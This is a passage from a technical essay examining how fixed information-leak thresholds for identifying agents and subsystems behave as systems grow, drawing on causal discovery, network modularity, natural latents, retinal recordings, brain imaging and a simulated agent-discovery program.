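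The observer also needs the distribution of X given Z. For a proposed agent, this distribution describes how the interior responds to its boundary, which may be what the observer hoped to learn. Banerjee analyses what happens when the observer has to estimate the distribution, but leaves the high-dimensional case to future work.

Sparsity reduces the cost of testing many components. Gao, Wang and Aragam (2025), in *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing*, consider networks of directed links in which at most one path connects any two components. The number of observations needed to recover such a network, apart from link directions that no observational data could settle, is proportional to

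log N / c^α

where c is the weakest dependence that the observer must detect and α depends on the type of data. For Gaussian variables α is 2. Going from a thousand components to a million only doubles the number of observations. The method conditions on at most one other component at a time, so it needs at most 30,420 tests for 40 components. For a million components the same count is about 5 × 10¹⁷, so computing time becomes the obstacle.

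This method doesn't work for networks with loops or very weak links. Gao and colleagues assume that any two linked components have a dependence of at least c, even given any one other component, and that the network's structure makes the other relevant dependences exactly zero. These are strong assumptions for systems with many small dependences.

Being able to intervene makes the biggest difference. Suppose an observer can set the inside and the boundary to chosen values, choose the outside's state at random, and run the system for one step. If the inside's next state depends on the outside's state, the outside influenced it without going through the boundary. Because the boundary has the same value in every run, this is an ordinary comparison between groups, and shuffling controls false alarms without assuming smoothness. Detecting a shift from 50% to 51% in the probability that one bit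 is 1, with the same error rates as before, takes about 39,000 runs in each group.

An observer who intervenes on the system measures influence, in Dobrushin's sense, only for the settings tried. With 40 two-valued components there are about 10¹² settings, and a leak that occurs in only one of them is easy to miss. The observer may also put the system into states it would never reach on its own, and find leaks that don't affect its normal behavior. To convert the results into bits of infiltration, the observer still needs to know how often each setting occurs when nobody intervenes.

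## What happens to a fixed threshold as components are added

Even with unlimited data, an observer has to decide whether to keep the same threshold as a system grows. A threshold ε is informative only if some proposed subsystems pass and others fail, and if the difference between them matters. A fixed ε can lose both properties as the number of components N increases.

Suppose a system is cut in half, each component depends directly only on its nearest neighbours, and each pair of neighbours shares 0.001 bits. With dependence this weak, the two halves share roughly 0.001 bits for each neighbouring pair that the cut separates.

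| Arrangement | Leak with a million components | Leak with ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Square sheet | 1 bit | 100 bits |
| Cube | 10 bits | about 4,600 bits |

With ε at 0.01 bits, the halves of the row pass at any size, while the halves of the cube fail once its side is longer than three components. The middle of the row is no more a natural boundary than the middle of the cube, so the result depends on the system's shape and hardly at all on whether the system has natural parts.

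### Strong links that cancel

Strongly connected components can show little dependence, because the effects of two strong connections can cancel. Statisticians have studied this closely in causal discovery, which tries to recover a network of directed links from data. One popular method, the PC algorithm, starts by linking every pair of components, then removes a link whenever the pair looks independent given some set of other components, which may be empty.

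The method assumes faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences except those the network implies. The usual defence is that an exact cancellation has probability zero. But with limited data, the algorithm has to treat very small dependences as zero, so near-cancellations matter too.

*Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) examines how common these near-cancellations are in linear networks with Gaussian noise. Two components in such a network are conditionally independent exactly when their partial correlation is zero. The partial correlation is the correlation left after removing the linear effects of the components already known. A network is λ-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that its links don't force to zero is larger than λ in absolute value. The threshold λ is much like ε, and a λ of 0.01 corresponds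 to a leak of about 0.00007 bits.

Their smallest example has three components:

X₁ = noise

X₂ = aX₁ + noise

X₃ = bX₁ + cX₂ + noise

X₁ affects X₃ directly with strength b, and through X₂ with strength a × c. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is b + ac, which is zero when the two effects cancel. If a = 0.8, c = 0.5 and b = −0.39, they almost cancel, and X₁ and X₃ share about 0.00006 bits of information. Given X₂, however, they share 0.064 bits, about 1,100 times as much. Similarly, X₁ and X₂ look independent given X₃ whenever a = bc, and the PC algorithm would then delete a real link between them.

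To see how often this happens, we can treat a, b and c as the coordinates of a point in a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. There are six covariances to check, because each of the three pairs is checked with and without the third component known. Each covariance is zero only on a surface, but a tolerance of λ thickens that surface into a slab with volume. With ten components, there are 11,520 combinations of a pair and a set of known components. The equations also contain longer products of coefficients, so the surfaces can curve more and their slabs can fill more of the space.

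Uhler and colleagues proved lower limits on the share of networks that violate the condition, assuming that each coefficient is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1:

- For a tree, with every link pointing away from the root, the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(N−1).
- For a ring, whose arrows don't all point the same way round, it is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(N + (N−1)(N−2)/2).
- For a bipartite network in which one component links to N − 2 others, and each of those links to a final one, it is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^((N−2)(2^(N−3) + 1)).

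With λ = 0.01, these limits are:

| Components | Tree | Ring | Bipartite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 9% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 17% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The figures for trees overstate the problem for someone looking for boundaries. A tree has only one route between any two components, so no dependences can cancel, and the violations come from weak links that an observer would probably be glad to ignore. The other two shapes have several routes between the same components, so even strong dependences can cancel.

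Simulations support this distinction. Uhler and colleagues generated 10,000 random networks for each combination of size and density. With ten components and about two neighbours each, roughly 90% of networks violated the condition at λ = 0.01, and about 70% did even at λ = 0.001. The team then excluded weak links by requiring every coefficient to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This reduced violations greatly in trees, somewhat in rings and hardly at all in the bipartite networks.

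An algorithm may not need every partial correlation to be large, so Uhler and colleagues also tested a weaker condition that covers only linked pairs and certain pairs with a common neighbour. Under this condition, the lower limit falls from 37% to 25% for a ring of ten components but doesn't change for the bipartite network.

The assumption about the coefficients matters more. Real systems don't draw their coefficients at random, and the share of violations would fall if most coefficients were close to 1 or −1 and rise if most were close to zero. Agents may also produce cancellations by design. A good thermostat heats a room by as much as the weather cools it, so the indoor temperature looks independent of the weather even though the weather affects it both directly and through the heating. A test that used only those two variables would therefore find less dependence the better the regulation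 worked.

More data allows a smaller λ, but the amount needed grows quickly with the size of the system. For consistent recovery, λ has to be of the order of

√(k log N / n)

where k is the largest number of neighbours any component has and n is the number of observations. Ignoring constants, a million observations and three neighbours per component give a λ of about 0.004. At least 31% of random trees with 100 components then violate the condition, and about 99% of those with 1,000.

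For the lower limit on violations to approach zero, n must grow faster than N² for trees with a fixed number of neighbours, faster than N⁴ for rings under the full condition (N² under the weaker one), and exponentially for the bipartite networks. Gao and colleagues needed a number of observations proportional only to log N, but they held the weakest dependence fixed as the system grew. In a random tree with N − 1 links, the weakest coefficient is typically around 1/N, and substituting this into their formula gives N² log N.

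Uhler and colleagues mention a proposed, less restrictive assumption under which the algorithm may label some links "undecidable". A criterion for agents could do the same when the data fit either a weak connection or a cancellation.

### From linked pairs to groups

After identifying which pairs exceed the threshold, an observer still has to group the components into subsystems. The obvious rule is to link every pair whose leak exceeds ε and treat each connected group as one subsystem. As components are added, this rule can suddenly merge almost all of them into a single subsystem.

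Suppose each pair of components exceeds the threshold, and is therefore linked, with probability 0.001, independently of the other pairs. In a system of 500 components, each has about half a link on average. Following the links from one component leads to an average of about half a new component, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of about two including the first. The largest group usually has about ten members.

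At around 1,000 components, the average number of links reaches one and the sum no longer converges. Beyond that point, one giant group appears. A component stays outside it only if none of its links lead there, so when components have d links on average, the share S inside the giant group satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−dS)

With 1,500 components, the giant group holds about 58% of them, and with 2,000 it holds about 80%. With 5,000 components, d is 5 and the group holds about 99%. At each of these sizes, 99.9% of pairs pass the test.

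To avoid a giant group, the observer has to keep the share of linked pairs below about 1/N, which means raising ε as the system grows. Suppose all the components are independent bits, so only sampling noise pushes pairs over the threshold. With n observations, a threshold of 7.8/n bits links one pair in a thousand. To keep the average at one link per component, the threshold must be about 17/n bits for a million components and 30/n bits for ten billion.

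This conflicts with the earlier guarantees about the whole system, which require ε to fall at least as fast as 1/N. A single threshold can meet both requirements only if the leaks are clearly divided into large and negligible ones.

The members of a connected group may also depend on each other only weakly. In the earlier row of bits, each pair of neighbours shares about 0.0003 bits of information. A threshold of 0.0002 bits joins the whole row into one group, however long it is, and a threshold of 0.0004 bits leaves every bit separate. Chains of links could likewise merge agents that only interact, as happened in a program that searches for agents in simulations.

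The problem can be better or worse in real networks than in random ones. If components interact only with their neighbours in space, each has a limited number of links however large N is, so adding components doesn't by itself create a giant group. On a large square grid, for example, a giant group appears when more than half of the neighbouring pairs exceed the threshold, regardless of the grid's size.

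Real networks are also often clustered, with most links inside small groups. Suppose the 5,000 components form 100 clusters of 50, and all of the roughly 12,500 links fall inside clusters. No group can then have more than 50 members. But a few links between clusters can remove this limit. If 250 of the links connect randomly chosen clusters instead, each cluster has five outside links on average, and about 99% of the clusters join a single group. Those 250 links are about one for every 50,000 pairs of components in different clusters.

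Hubs make merging even easier. If five hubs each link to 400 randomly chosen components out of 5,000, they join about 1,700 components into one group, although the average component has only 0.8 links. The same number of links placed at random would form only small groups.

### The resolution limit

Network scientists often avoid a fixed threshold by asking whether a group has more internal links than chance would predict. The standard measure is modularity:

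Q = Σ over groups of [ l/L − (D/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside a group, and D is the sum of the link counts of the group's members. The first term is the share of links inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the links were rewired at random while each component kept its number of links. The best partition has the highest Q.

Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007) that this method can't detect small groups in a large network. Merging two groups, A and B, raises Q whenever the number of links between them exceeds

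D_A × D_B / 2L

As L grows, this number shrinks. Once it falls below one, a single link is enough to merge the groups.

They illustrated this with a ring of small groups. Each group has five components, all linked to one another, and one link joins it to the next group. With 20 groups, the best partition keeps them all separate. With 30 groups, each with the same internal links as before, keeping them separate scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.888.

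Maximizing modularity merges two groups of equal size joined by one link if each group's total degree D is below √(2L), where L is the number of links in the whole network. This happens to groups with fewer than about 700 internal links in a network with a million links, and to groups with fewer than about 70,000 in a network with ten billion. If modularity defines agents, the number of agents in one place therefore depends on how large the rest of the network is, which seems wrong for a definition of an agent.

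Replacing the chance level with a fixed density removes this dependence, because two groups then merge only if the share of possible links between them exceeds a constant. But that constant is another fixed threshold that somebody has to choose.

### Natural latents and tiny mixtures

Some proposals describe what two parts of a system have in common, as well as how much they share. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent as a variable that makes the parts independent once the observer knows it, and that can be determined from each part alone. The temperature of a gas is an example, because distant regions are roughly independent given the temperature, and any one of them is enough to determine it.

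If two observers assign the same probabilities to the parts, and each has a natural latent for them, each latent determines the other, so the observers have found the same variable even if they describe it differently. The result approximately holds when there are small errors in the two conditions, but the error bound grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest combining parts to limit this. For example, to find the bias of a die from 1,000 rolls, one can treat the rolls as two parts of 500 instead of 1,000 separate parts.

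The result is not robust to small disagreements about the probabilities themselves. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows this with two parts of a million random bits each. The second part is an exact copy of the first in one distribution and independent of it in the other. Observer P gives the independent distribution a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the copying distribution the rest. Observer Q reverses these probabilities.

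Under P, the value of the first part is a natural latent with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Under Q, a variable that carries no information is a natural latent with about the same error. At any realistic threshold, one would therefore conclude that the parts share a million bits under P and nothing under Q.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two observers' distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, and it barely grows with the system. For parts of ten billion bits, keeping the error at a billionth of a bit requires a mixing probability of about 2⁻⁶³, which gives a divergence of about 63 bits. The divergence between two observers can therefore be tiny relative to the size of the system even when they disagree completely about its structure.

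A related problem arises with only one observer. Suppose two subsystems are normally independent, but one copies the other with a probability of one in a million. Subsystems of 1,000 bits then leak about 0.001 bits on average, while subsystems of a million bits leak about one bit. Under a threshold of 0.01 bits, the small subsystems count as approximately independent and the large ones don't, even though copying is equally rare in both.

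Readers of the post questioned whether robustness to such changes is desirable. One pointed out that a short paper can report a decisive experiment and rightly change how scientists divide up the brain. P and Q are also far apart in total variation distance, which is almost 1, so a single observation would nearly always show which of them is right. The example is therefore better evidence against judging closeness by the number of bits relative to system size than against natural latents in general.

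The July 2024 addendum to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a partial fix, which builds a latent by redrawing each part at random from its probabilities given the others. In the example, P's and Q's new latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but P and Q now agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what each value of the latent implies. The addendum proves a similar bound for any two distributions, but that bound loosens in proportion to the number of parts, and the post calls it mediocre.

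A follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), adds the requirement that the latent's errors don't change when the mixing probabilities change slightly. A latent that meets this requirement is also approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. The bound on the error for each distribution is the mixture's error divided by that distribution's probability. If a distribution has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the mixture's error is a billionth of a bit, the bound is about a million bits, so the guarantee is useful only for distributions with a reasonably large probability in the mixture.

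Another option is to change how one measures error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaces a flawed proof about redrawn latents, which used Kullback–Leibler divergence, with one that uses Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure compares each of two distributions with their average and never exceeds one bit. The new proof shows that redrawing a latent from one of two parts leaves every error at no more than five times the sum of the original errors. The theorem concerns a single distribution, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between P and Q. But their Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost one bit, which correctly indicates that they are very different. In a large system, however, many pairs of distributions are close to this maximum, so the measure can no longer rank them.

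Requiring the conditions to hold exactly doesn't avoid these difficulties. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of two identical fair bits. If one has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random bit, the two still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but a constant is now the only variable that an observer could compute with certainty from either bit alone.

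The criteria may fail even with a tolerance. For two nearly identical Gaussian signals, the simplest variable that makes them exactly independent has about half a bit of uncertainty given either signal. It would fail a threshold of 0.01 bits, however closely the signals match. If each part consists of 1,000 independent signals of this kind, the same construction has about 500 bits of uncertainty.

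### Ways to scale the threshold

An observer could keep the earlier guarantee about the whole system by letting ε shrink as the system grows, but then whether a component passes depends on the size of the system. With a limit of 0.029 bits on total correlation, a component that shares 0.001 bits with the rest passes in a system of ten and fails in a system of 100, even if the 90 new components are unrelated to it. Limiting the sum of the leaks directly avoids this, because unrelated components add nothing to the sum.

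The threshold also soon becomes too small to test. For ten billion components it is 3 × 10⁻¹² bits, and detecting a dependence that small takes about two trillion observations, even between two binary variables.

Dividing the leak by the subsystem's own entropy lets us compare subsystems of different sizes. If a subsystem with a million bits of entropy leaks 1,000 bits, the leak is 0.1% of its entropy, and it seems fair to call the subsystem mostly self-contained. But a small fraction can still be important, since a 256-bit encryption key would be less than 0.03% of the same subsystem's entropy.

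The fraction is also easy to reduce artificially. If a ten-bit subsystem leaks five bits, adding 990 random bits to it lowers the fraction from 50% to 0.5%. Any large enough block of a three-dimensional grid passes a fixed threshold, wherever the observer places it, because its entropy grows with its volume and its leak only with its surface area. If each cell has about one bit of entropy and each surface cell leaks 0.1 bits, a cube with sides of ten cells leaks about 5%, and one with sides of 1,000 cells leaks about 0.06%.

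A limit on the total influence on each component, as in Dobrushin's condition, can stay the same as N grows, and it detects parity-like dependence. It shows whether influence stays contained throughout a system, but it doesn't show where one agent ends and another begins. To test a proposed boundary, an observer can add up only the influences that cross it.

The sum is hard to measure because an observer has to estimate many tiny influences, each with some error. With a million outside components, overestimating each influence by just 0.001 adds 1,000 to a sum whose limit is one. In practice, the observer needs to know in advance which influences are zero, for example from a wiring diagram. Limiting the sum also rejects harmless systems with hubs, unless the observer uses the eigenvalue version.

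The remaining option is to base ε on how much it costs to ignore the leak. Critch's infiltration already has this form, because it measures lost predictive accuracy. One can extend the idea to decisions. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an observer who chooses the best action while treating two subsystems as independent loses at most

2√(0.35ε)

on average compared with the best possible choice. A leak of 0.0001 bits costs at most about 0.012, for any number of components. Of the four approaches, only this one gives a reason for choosing a particular number.

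If the threshold depends on the observer's purpose, the number of agents is no longer a fact about the system alone. A leak of 0.01 bits per step may be harmless to someone forecasting one step ahead, but up to 100 bits could escape over 10,000 steps, which may matter a great deal to someone trying to contain the system. The first observer could reasonably treat the two sides as separate while the second does not.

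The guarantee also assumes that the observer's actions don't change how the subsystems behave. If they do, the loss measured on ordinary data can be a poor guide, because an action may push the system into states where the leak is much larger. The observer then has to measure the loss in the states those actions produce.

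## Evidence from recordings of neurons

Most of the systems discussed so far were invented as illustrations, but weak dependences also add up in a real system, the salamander retina. Experimenters can record many of the cells in a small patch of retina at once, so they can compare the dependence between pairs of cells with the dependence within whole groups.

### Forty cells in a salamander's retina

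In 2006, Schneidman and colleagues laid a piece of retina on an array of electrodes and showed it films of natural scenes. For about an hour, they recorded 40 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain as brief electrical pulses called spikes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond bins and wrote 1 for each cell that spiked in a bin and 0 for each cell that didn't, so the state of the network in each bin was a string of 40 bits.

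The correlations between pairs ranged from −0.03 to 0.5, but 90% of them fell between −0.02 and 0.1. They were weak, but the recording was long enough to rule out chance for most pairs. On average, a cell spiked in about 3.5% of bins. Two cells with that spike rate and a correlation of 0.1 share about 0.004 bits of information, so at a threshold of 0.01 bits, at least 90% of pairs would count as independent.

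Treating all 40 cells as independent gives very inaccurate predictions. Ten of them would spike in the same bin about once every three weeks, but this happened several times a minute. The errors for particular patterns in groups of ten cells were just as large. One pattern with five active cells appeared once a minute, when the predicted rate was once in three years. Another should have appeared every three seconds but appeared only three times in an hour. Among patterns with the same number of spikes, those predicted to be common tended to be rare.

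### The pairwise maximum entropy model

There are two possible explanations. The retina might contain dependences among three or more cells that no pair reveals, like the parities described earlier, or the weak pair correlations might simply add up. To find out, Schneidman and colleagues fitted the greatest-entropy distribution that Azhar and Bialek later expanded, using only each cell's spike rate and each pair's correlation. It gives each state the probability

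P(σ) = (1/Z) × exp( Σ hᵢσᵢ + Σ over pairs Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ )

Here σᵢ is 1 if cell i spikes and −1 if it is silent, hᵢ is the cell's bias, Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between cells i and j, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists use the same formula, the Ising model, for magnets. For ten cells, the model has 55 parameters, while an arbitrary distribution over their states has 1,023. Fitting the firing rates and pairwise correlations fixes all of the model's parameters, so its predictions for whole patterns are a fair test.

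The 90% figure given earlier for groups of ten cells comes from this model. An observer would typically need thousands of independent bins to tell its predictions from the data, about a hundred times as many as for the independent model. The result held for other films and for guinea pig retinas. In cultured cortical neurons, the model captured over 95% of the total correlation.

All the cells were responding to the same film, which could have made them correlated even if they didn't interact. The team also tried a model in which each cell's spike rate follows the film and the cells are otherwise independent. This model has around 10,000 parameters, yet it captured less of the total correlation than the pairwise model in 232 of 250 groups. So even an observer who knows what the retina is seeing can't treat its cells as independent.

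The correlation between two cells can also be a poor guide to their coupling. In one group, cells A and B had a correlation of 0.11 but almost no coupling, because both were strongly coupled to a third cell. In another group, A and B had a clear positive coupling but a correlation of only −0.005, because their couplings to a third cell counteracted it. About 40% of all triangles of cells contained a conflict of this kind. So the cancellations that trouble causal discovery in random networks are also quite common in a model of a real network. However, Meshulam and Bialek (2024) warn in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* that the couplings needn't correspond to physical connections.

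### The dispute over extrapolation

In groups of up to 15 cells, total correlation grew as N to the power 1.98 ± 0.04, almost exactly as the pair sum does (N²). Simulations of the fitted model suggested that this growth continued up to 40 cells. Schneidman and colleagues calculated that, if it continued further, total correlation would equal the sum of the cells' separate entropies at about 200 cells, and the network would be frozen in a single state. The uncertainty about one cell also fell in proportion to the number of other cells observed, and if that trend continued, it would reach zero near 200 cells.

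Schneidman and colleagues expected groups of about 200 cells to be strongly ordered, and found it suggestive that the patch of retina with the strongest correlations contains about 175 cells. They didn't expect literal freezing, since the cells keep firing in varied patterns. They thought the conflicting couplings would leave the network with several preferred patterns instead of one.

On this trend, the total correlation of ten cells is only about 5% of the sum of their entropies, but the independent model misestimates the probability of one of their patterns by a factor of more than a million. Total correlation is an average weighted by probability, so rare patterns contribute little to it. A small value therefore gives limited reassurance about rare joint events.

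In *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008) objected to the extrapolation. Adding a cell can never lower the entropy of the whole. But if total correlation grew as N² and reached the sum of the individual cells' entropies at 200 cells, the entropy of the whole would peak at 100 cells and then fall. The trend must therefore break down by 100 cells, and they concluded that the critical size has "essentially no meaning".

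They also questioned whether the success of the pairwise model in small groups tells us anything about large ones. When spikes are rare and the group is small, most bins contain no spikes, one or two. The pairwise model gets these about right by construction, and can go seriously wrong only when three or more cells spike together. Let Δ be the share of the total correlation that the model misses, and ν the average probability that a cell spikes in a bin. For small groups,

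Δ ≈ g × (N − 2) × ν

where g depends on the correlations but not on N. A small enough group will therefore fit well whatever the larger system is like. Only groups much larger than 1/ν cells are informative, and for the retina 1/ν is about 29.

Shorter bins make ν smaller and so improve the pairwise model's fit, but they also make neighbouring bins depend strongly on each other, and the model treats bins as independent. Roudi and colleagues cite a study of cortical neurons in which the pairwise model described the patterns within single bins well but their order in time poorly.

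Azhar and Bialek tested whether the success in the retina was merely a result of weak correlations. They multiplied every measured correlation by a factor F and calculated the entropy with more and more terms of their expansion, up to the fourth order. If the correlations are weak in the relevant sense, each further term should be a smaller correction.

With 20 cells, the expansion converged only when F was about 0.3. At half the real correlation strength, the third-order term was already as large as the second-order one. At full strength, the expansion seemed to converge for five cells, but not for 10, 15 or 20. For a patch of 200 cells, the expansion was estimated to work only if the correlations were about ten times weaker than the real ones.

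The two papers seem to disagree about ten cells, which Roudi and colleagues place close to the regime where success is guaranteed and Azhar and Bialek place outside theirs. This is partly because Roudi and colleagues expand in spikes per bin, while Azhar and Bialek expand in correlations. Ten retinal cells also seem to lie near the edge of the regime that Roudi and colleagues describe. In their simulations, the formula worked for up to ten cells when ν was 0.024 and up to seven when it was 0.029, but for no group size when it was 0.037. The retina's ν is about 0.035. Schneidman and colleagues also found that the share captured stayed near 90% when they changed the number of cells, whereas under the formula the missing share rises with N. Even so, if ten cells are only just outside the regime where success is guaranteed, they are a weak basis for claims about 200.

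Azhar and Bialek also conclude that the weakest correlation that can matter to the whole network shrinks as the network grows. In a large enough network, an experiment could therefore find no significant correlation in any pair even though the correlations together dominate the network's behaviour. If the correlation that matters shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of components, characterising a single pair in a network of a million components would take about 10¹² observations.

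### Recordings of a hundred cells and more

Larger recordings settled part of the argument. The main retinal experiment, described in *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), used a denser array that could record 160 of the roughly 200 ganglion cells in a patch 450 micrometres across. Meshulam and Bialek review the results.

As Roudi and colleagues had warned, the pairwise model became inadequate for larger groups of cells, though its errors were modest. With 40 cells, it was already off by a few percent on how often all the cells are silent. This error matters because the network is silent in about half of all time bins, so experimenters know the true figure very precisely. The errors grew with the number of cells. The remedy was to make the model also match how often exactly K cells are active, for every K. With 120 cells, this adds only about 120 parameters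 to the model's existing 7,260. Matching these counts also improved the predictions for triples of cells, even though the counts don't identify which cells are active. In groups of 100, the remaining errors for triples were small but still about three times the measurement error.

The network didn't freeze either. In this model, the entropy was about 25% lower than for independent cells, whereas extrapolating from the smaller groups would have given a 60% reduction for 120 cells. The comparison is rough, because the data come from different experiments and a maximum entropy model tends to overstate the true entropy. But the smaller reduction fits the objection that N² growth could not continue.

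The prediction of strong order fared better. The probability that two randomly chosen bins contain exactly the same pattern falls exponentially as cells are added if the cells are independent, but in the retina it fell far more slowly. If all the states that occur were equally likely, the entropy would equal minus the logarithm of this probability. At 120 cells, the entropy was about ten times larger. The network often returns to a few common patterns, especially silence, and spends the rest of its time in an enormous number of rare ones.

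The most important measure for drawing boundaries is how well the other cells together predict a single one. With 120 cells, the states of the others predicted how an average cell's firing rate rises and falls during the film with a correlation of about 80%, without using any information about the film. In the studies Meshulam and Bialek cite, the prediction was still improving as more cells were added. So a cell can be nearly independent of almost every other cell taken singly and still depend heavily on all of them together. An observer who tested only pairs would therefore find roughly 120 separate units, even though testing each cell against all the rest might reveal none.

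The retina is an unusual part of the brain, but the same models passed similar tests on several tens of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and deciding. The researchers also looked for groups among these neurons by raising every cell's bias by the same amount in the fitted model and calculating the effect. Some sets of cells switched on together far more than they would have if each had responded alone, and in the real recordings the same sets stayed active together for relatively long periods. This is about as close as this work comes to identifying subsystems, though the researchers raised the biases only in the model, not in real neurons.

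Electrodes now record around a thousand cells almost routinely, and optical imaging is approaching a million. A pairwise model of a million cells would have 500 billion couplings. For very large networks, researchers have therefore turned to coarse-graining, which combines cells into larger units step by step and tracks how the statistics of their activity change. Meshulam and Bialek report that some of these statistics follow power laws, with exponents that are in some cases reproducible to the second decimal place. A power law does not single out any particular group size. If the dependence between groups also follows a power law, there may be no natural scale at which to draw a boundary, but this is a guess. Meshulam and Bialek leave open whether something simpler could produce the same scaling.

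### Weak links in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging covers the whole brain, but it measures blood oxygen instead of spikes, in small volumes called voxels. For *A small-world of weak ties provides optimal global integration of self-similar modules* (2011), Gallos, Makse and Sigman scanned 16 people who responded to a visual signal with one hand and a sound with the other. They linked two voxels whenever the correlation between their signals exceeded a cutoff, then gradually lowered the cutoff.

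Random links would have produced a single giant group at one critical cutoff. In the brain, the largest group grew in a series of jumps, each time by absorbing another module. In one person, three large modules were separate at a cutoff of 0.98 and joined at 0.975. Gallos and colleagues compare these links between modules to acquaintances, who connect circles of close friends in a well-known theory from sociology.

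These links are weak only compared with those inside the modules. If the signals were Gaussian, a correlation of 0.975 would mean about 2.2 bits of shared information, about 500 times as much as in the retinal pair with a correlation of 0.1. Gallos and colleagues say they can typically distinguish correlations 0.005 apart, which is the same as the gap between the cutoff that gives three modules and the cutoff that gives one. If an observer used a fixed cutoff in this range, the number of subsystems they found would depend on measurement error.

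When Gallos and colleagues randomly rewired 1% of the links in a module of about 4,000 voxels, its submodules disappeared. Clustering, a common measure of how often a voxel's neighbours are linked to each other, stayed high. A local measure can therefore remain high even after submodules have merged.

Some groups stayed separate over a wider range of cutoffs than others. One in the anterior cingulate, a region involved in cognitive control, remained separate well past the cutoffs at which the others had merged. For identifying subsystems, the range over which a group stays separate is probably more informative than its membership at any one cutoff.

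Blood vessels may explain part of the pattern, because neighbouring voxels share a blood supply and the vessels branch in a similar way. To reduce this problem, the team doubled the distance between voxels, which left an eighth as many, and repeated the analysis. The modules looked much the same but merged at a lower cutoff. The right threshold therefore depends on the size of the components, even for the same brain and task.

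### Carrying the results over to other systems

We can't infer from the retina alone how common it is for weak pair correlations to add up like this. Azhar and Bialek suggest looking at how the average squared correlation changes as components are added. If correlations reach only a limited distance, most pairs in a large system are too far apart to be correlated, so the average falls as 1/N and the pairwise contribution to total correlation per component stays bounded. If every component correlates with every other regardless of distance, the average stays the same and that contribution grows with N. Within a patch of salamander retina, correlations don't depend systematically on distance, so small groups there behave like the second case.

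In one study of primate retina, the couplings were mainly between neighbouring cells of the same type. Roudi and colleagues thought that those results might extrapolate to larger populations, because the difficulty of extrapolating then depends on the number of neighbours rather than on the total number of cells, N.

It is hard to establish whether a brain's connections are sparse enough for local dependence. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (Pessoa, 2014) describes a study that traced nerve fibres among 29 areas of the macaque cortex and found 66% of all possible connections, far more than the sparse coupling conjecture assumes. An imaging study of 600 human brain regions found fewer than 2%. The two studies differ in method and species, but also in how they divide the brain, and two large areas have more chances to be connected than two small ones. Long-range connections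 tend to be weak, but Pessoa argues that they matter a good deal, and that two regions can have strongly correlated activity without a strong connection. He also points out that if two processes each need their own region plus a shared one, neither can run in isolation, even if the two unshared regions are clearly separate.

The number 200 shouldn't be applied to other systems. It depends on the firing rates, the width of the bins and the films shown, and it didn't hold up even for the retina. The recordings also don't measure the leaks in the more demanding criteria. The couplings in these models are symmetric and describe one moment at a time, so they can't show which cell affects which. An unrecorded cell may be driving several of the recorded ones. Measuring Dobrushin's influence requires changing one cell while holding the others fixed. Measuring Critch's infiltration requires knowing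 how a group's next state depends on its present state and its boundary. But 120 cells have about 10³⁶ possible present states, and an hour of recording in 20-millisecond bins can sample at most 180,000 of them.

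## Experiments on simulated agents and trained neural networks

In a simulation or an artificial neural network, an experimenter can record every variable, repeat a run, and change one part to see what happens to the rest. Brain recordings cover only some of the cells and mostly show their activity without intervention. If approximate independence can pick out agents or modules anywhere, it should do so in simulations and artificial networks.

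### Searching for agents in a simulation

Unsupervised agent discovery is a method for finding agents in recordings whose variables have no labels. A label such as "player 1's position" already assigns a variable to an agent, so the method starts from bare columns of numbers. Its test data come from a simulation in which several simple controllers act in a shared environment. The program works through these steps:

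1. Drop the variables that show too little activity.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, so that variables with a lot of mutual information end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a leak of up to ε.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything else as external.

The blanket test is similar to Critch's infiltration. It checks whether the cluster's next internal state is independent of its surroundings' next state, given the cluster's present state.

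The program tries fewer clusters after every failure, which biases it towards large agents. A single cluster that contains every variable has nothing outside it, so it would pass at any ε. When the simulated agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly joined them into one. The program's author set ε as low as was practical, but suggests basing it on the loss of predictive accuracy, as in the last of the ways to scale a threshold described earlier.

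The program also merged agents that behaved identically. It treated several separate solar panels as one agent because they responded to sunlight in the same way. The panels don't affect each other and would be independent given the sunlight. But the program groups variables by unconditional mutual information before it looks for blankets, and identical panels have the highest possible mutual information.

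Unless the recording was long, the clustering misplaced variables that seldom change, so the controllers were rewritten to avoid rare changes. More data would help with the clustering, but a fixed threshold causes a problem that more data can't solve. If a variable, such as an emergency stop, flips once in a thousand steps, its next value has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, and nothing can provide more information about it than that. Its own leak therefore always falls below an ε of 0.02 bits and passes the test, whichever agent controls the variable.

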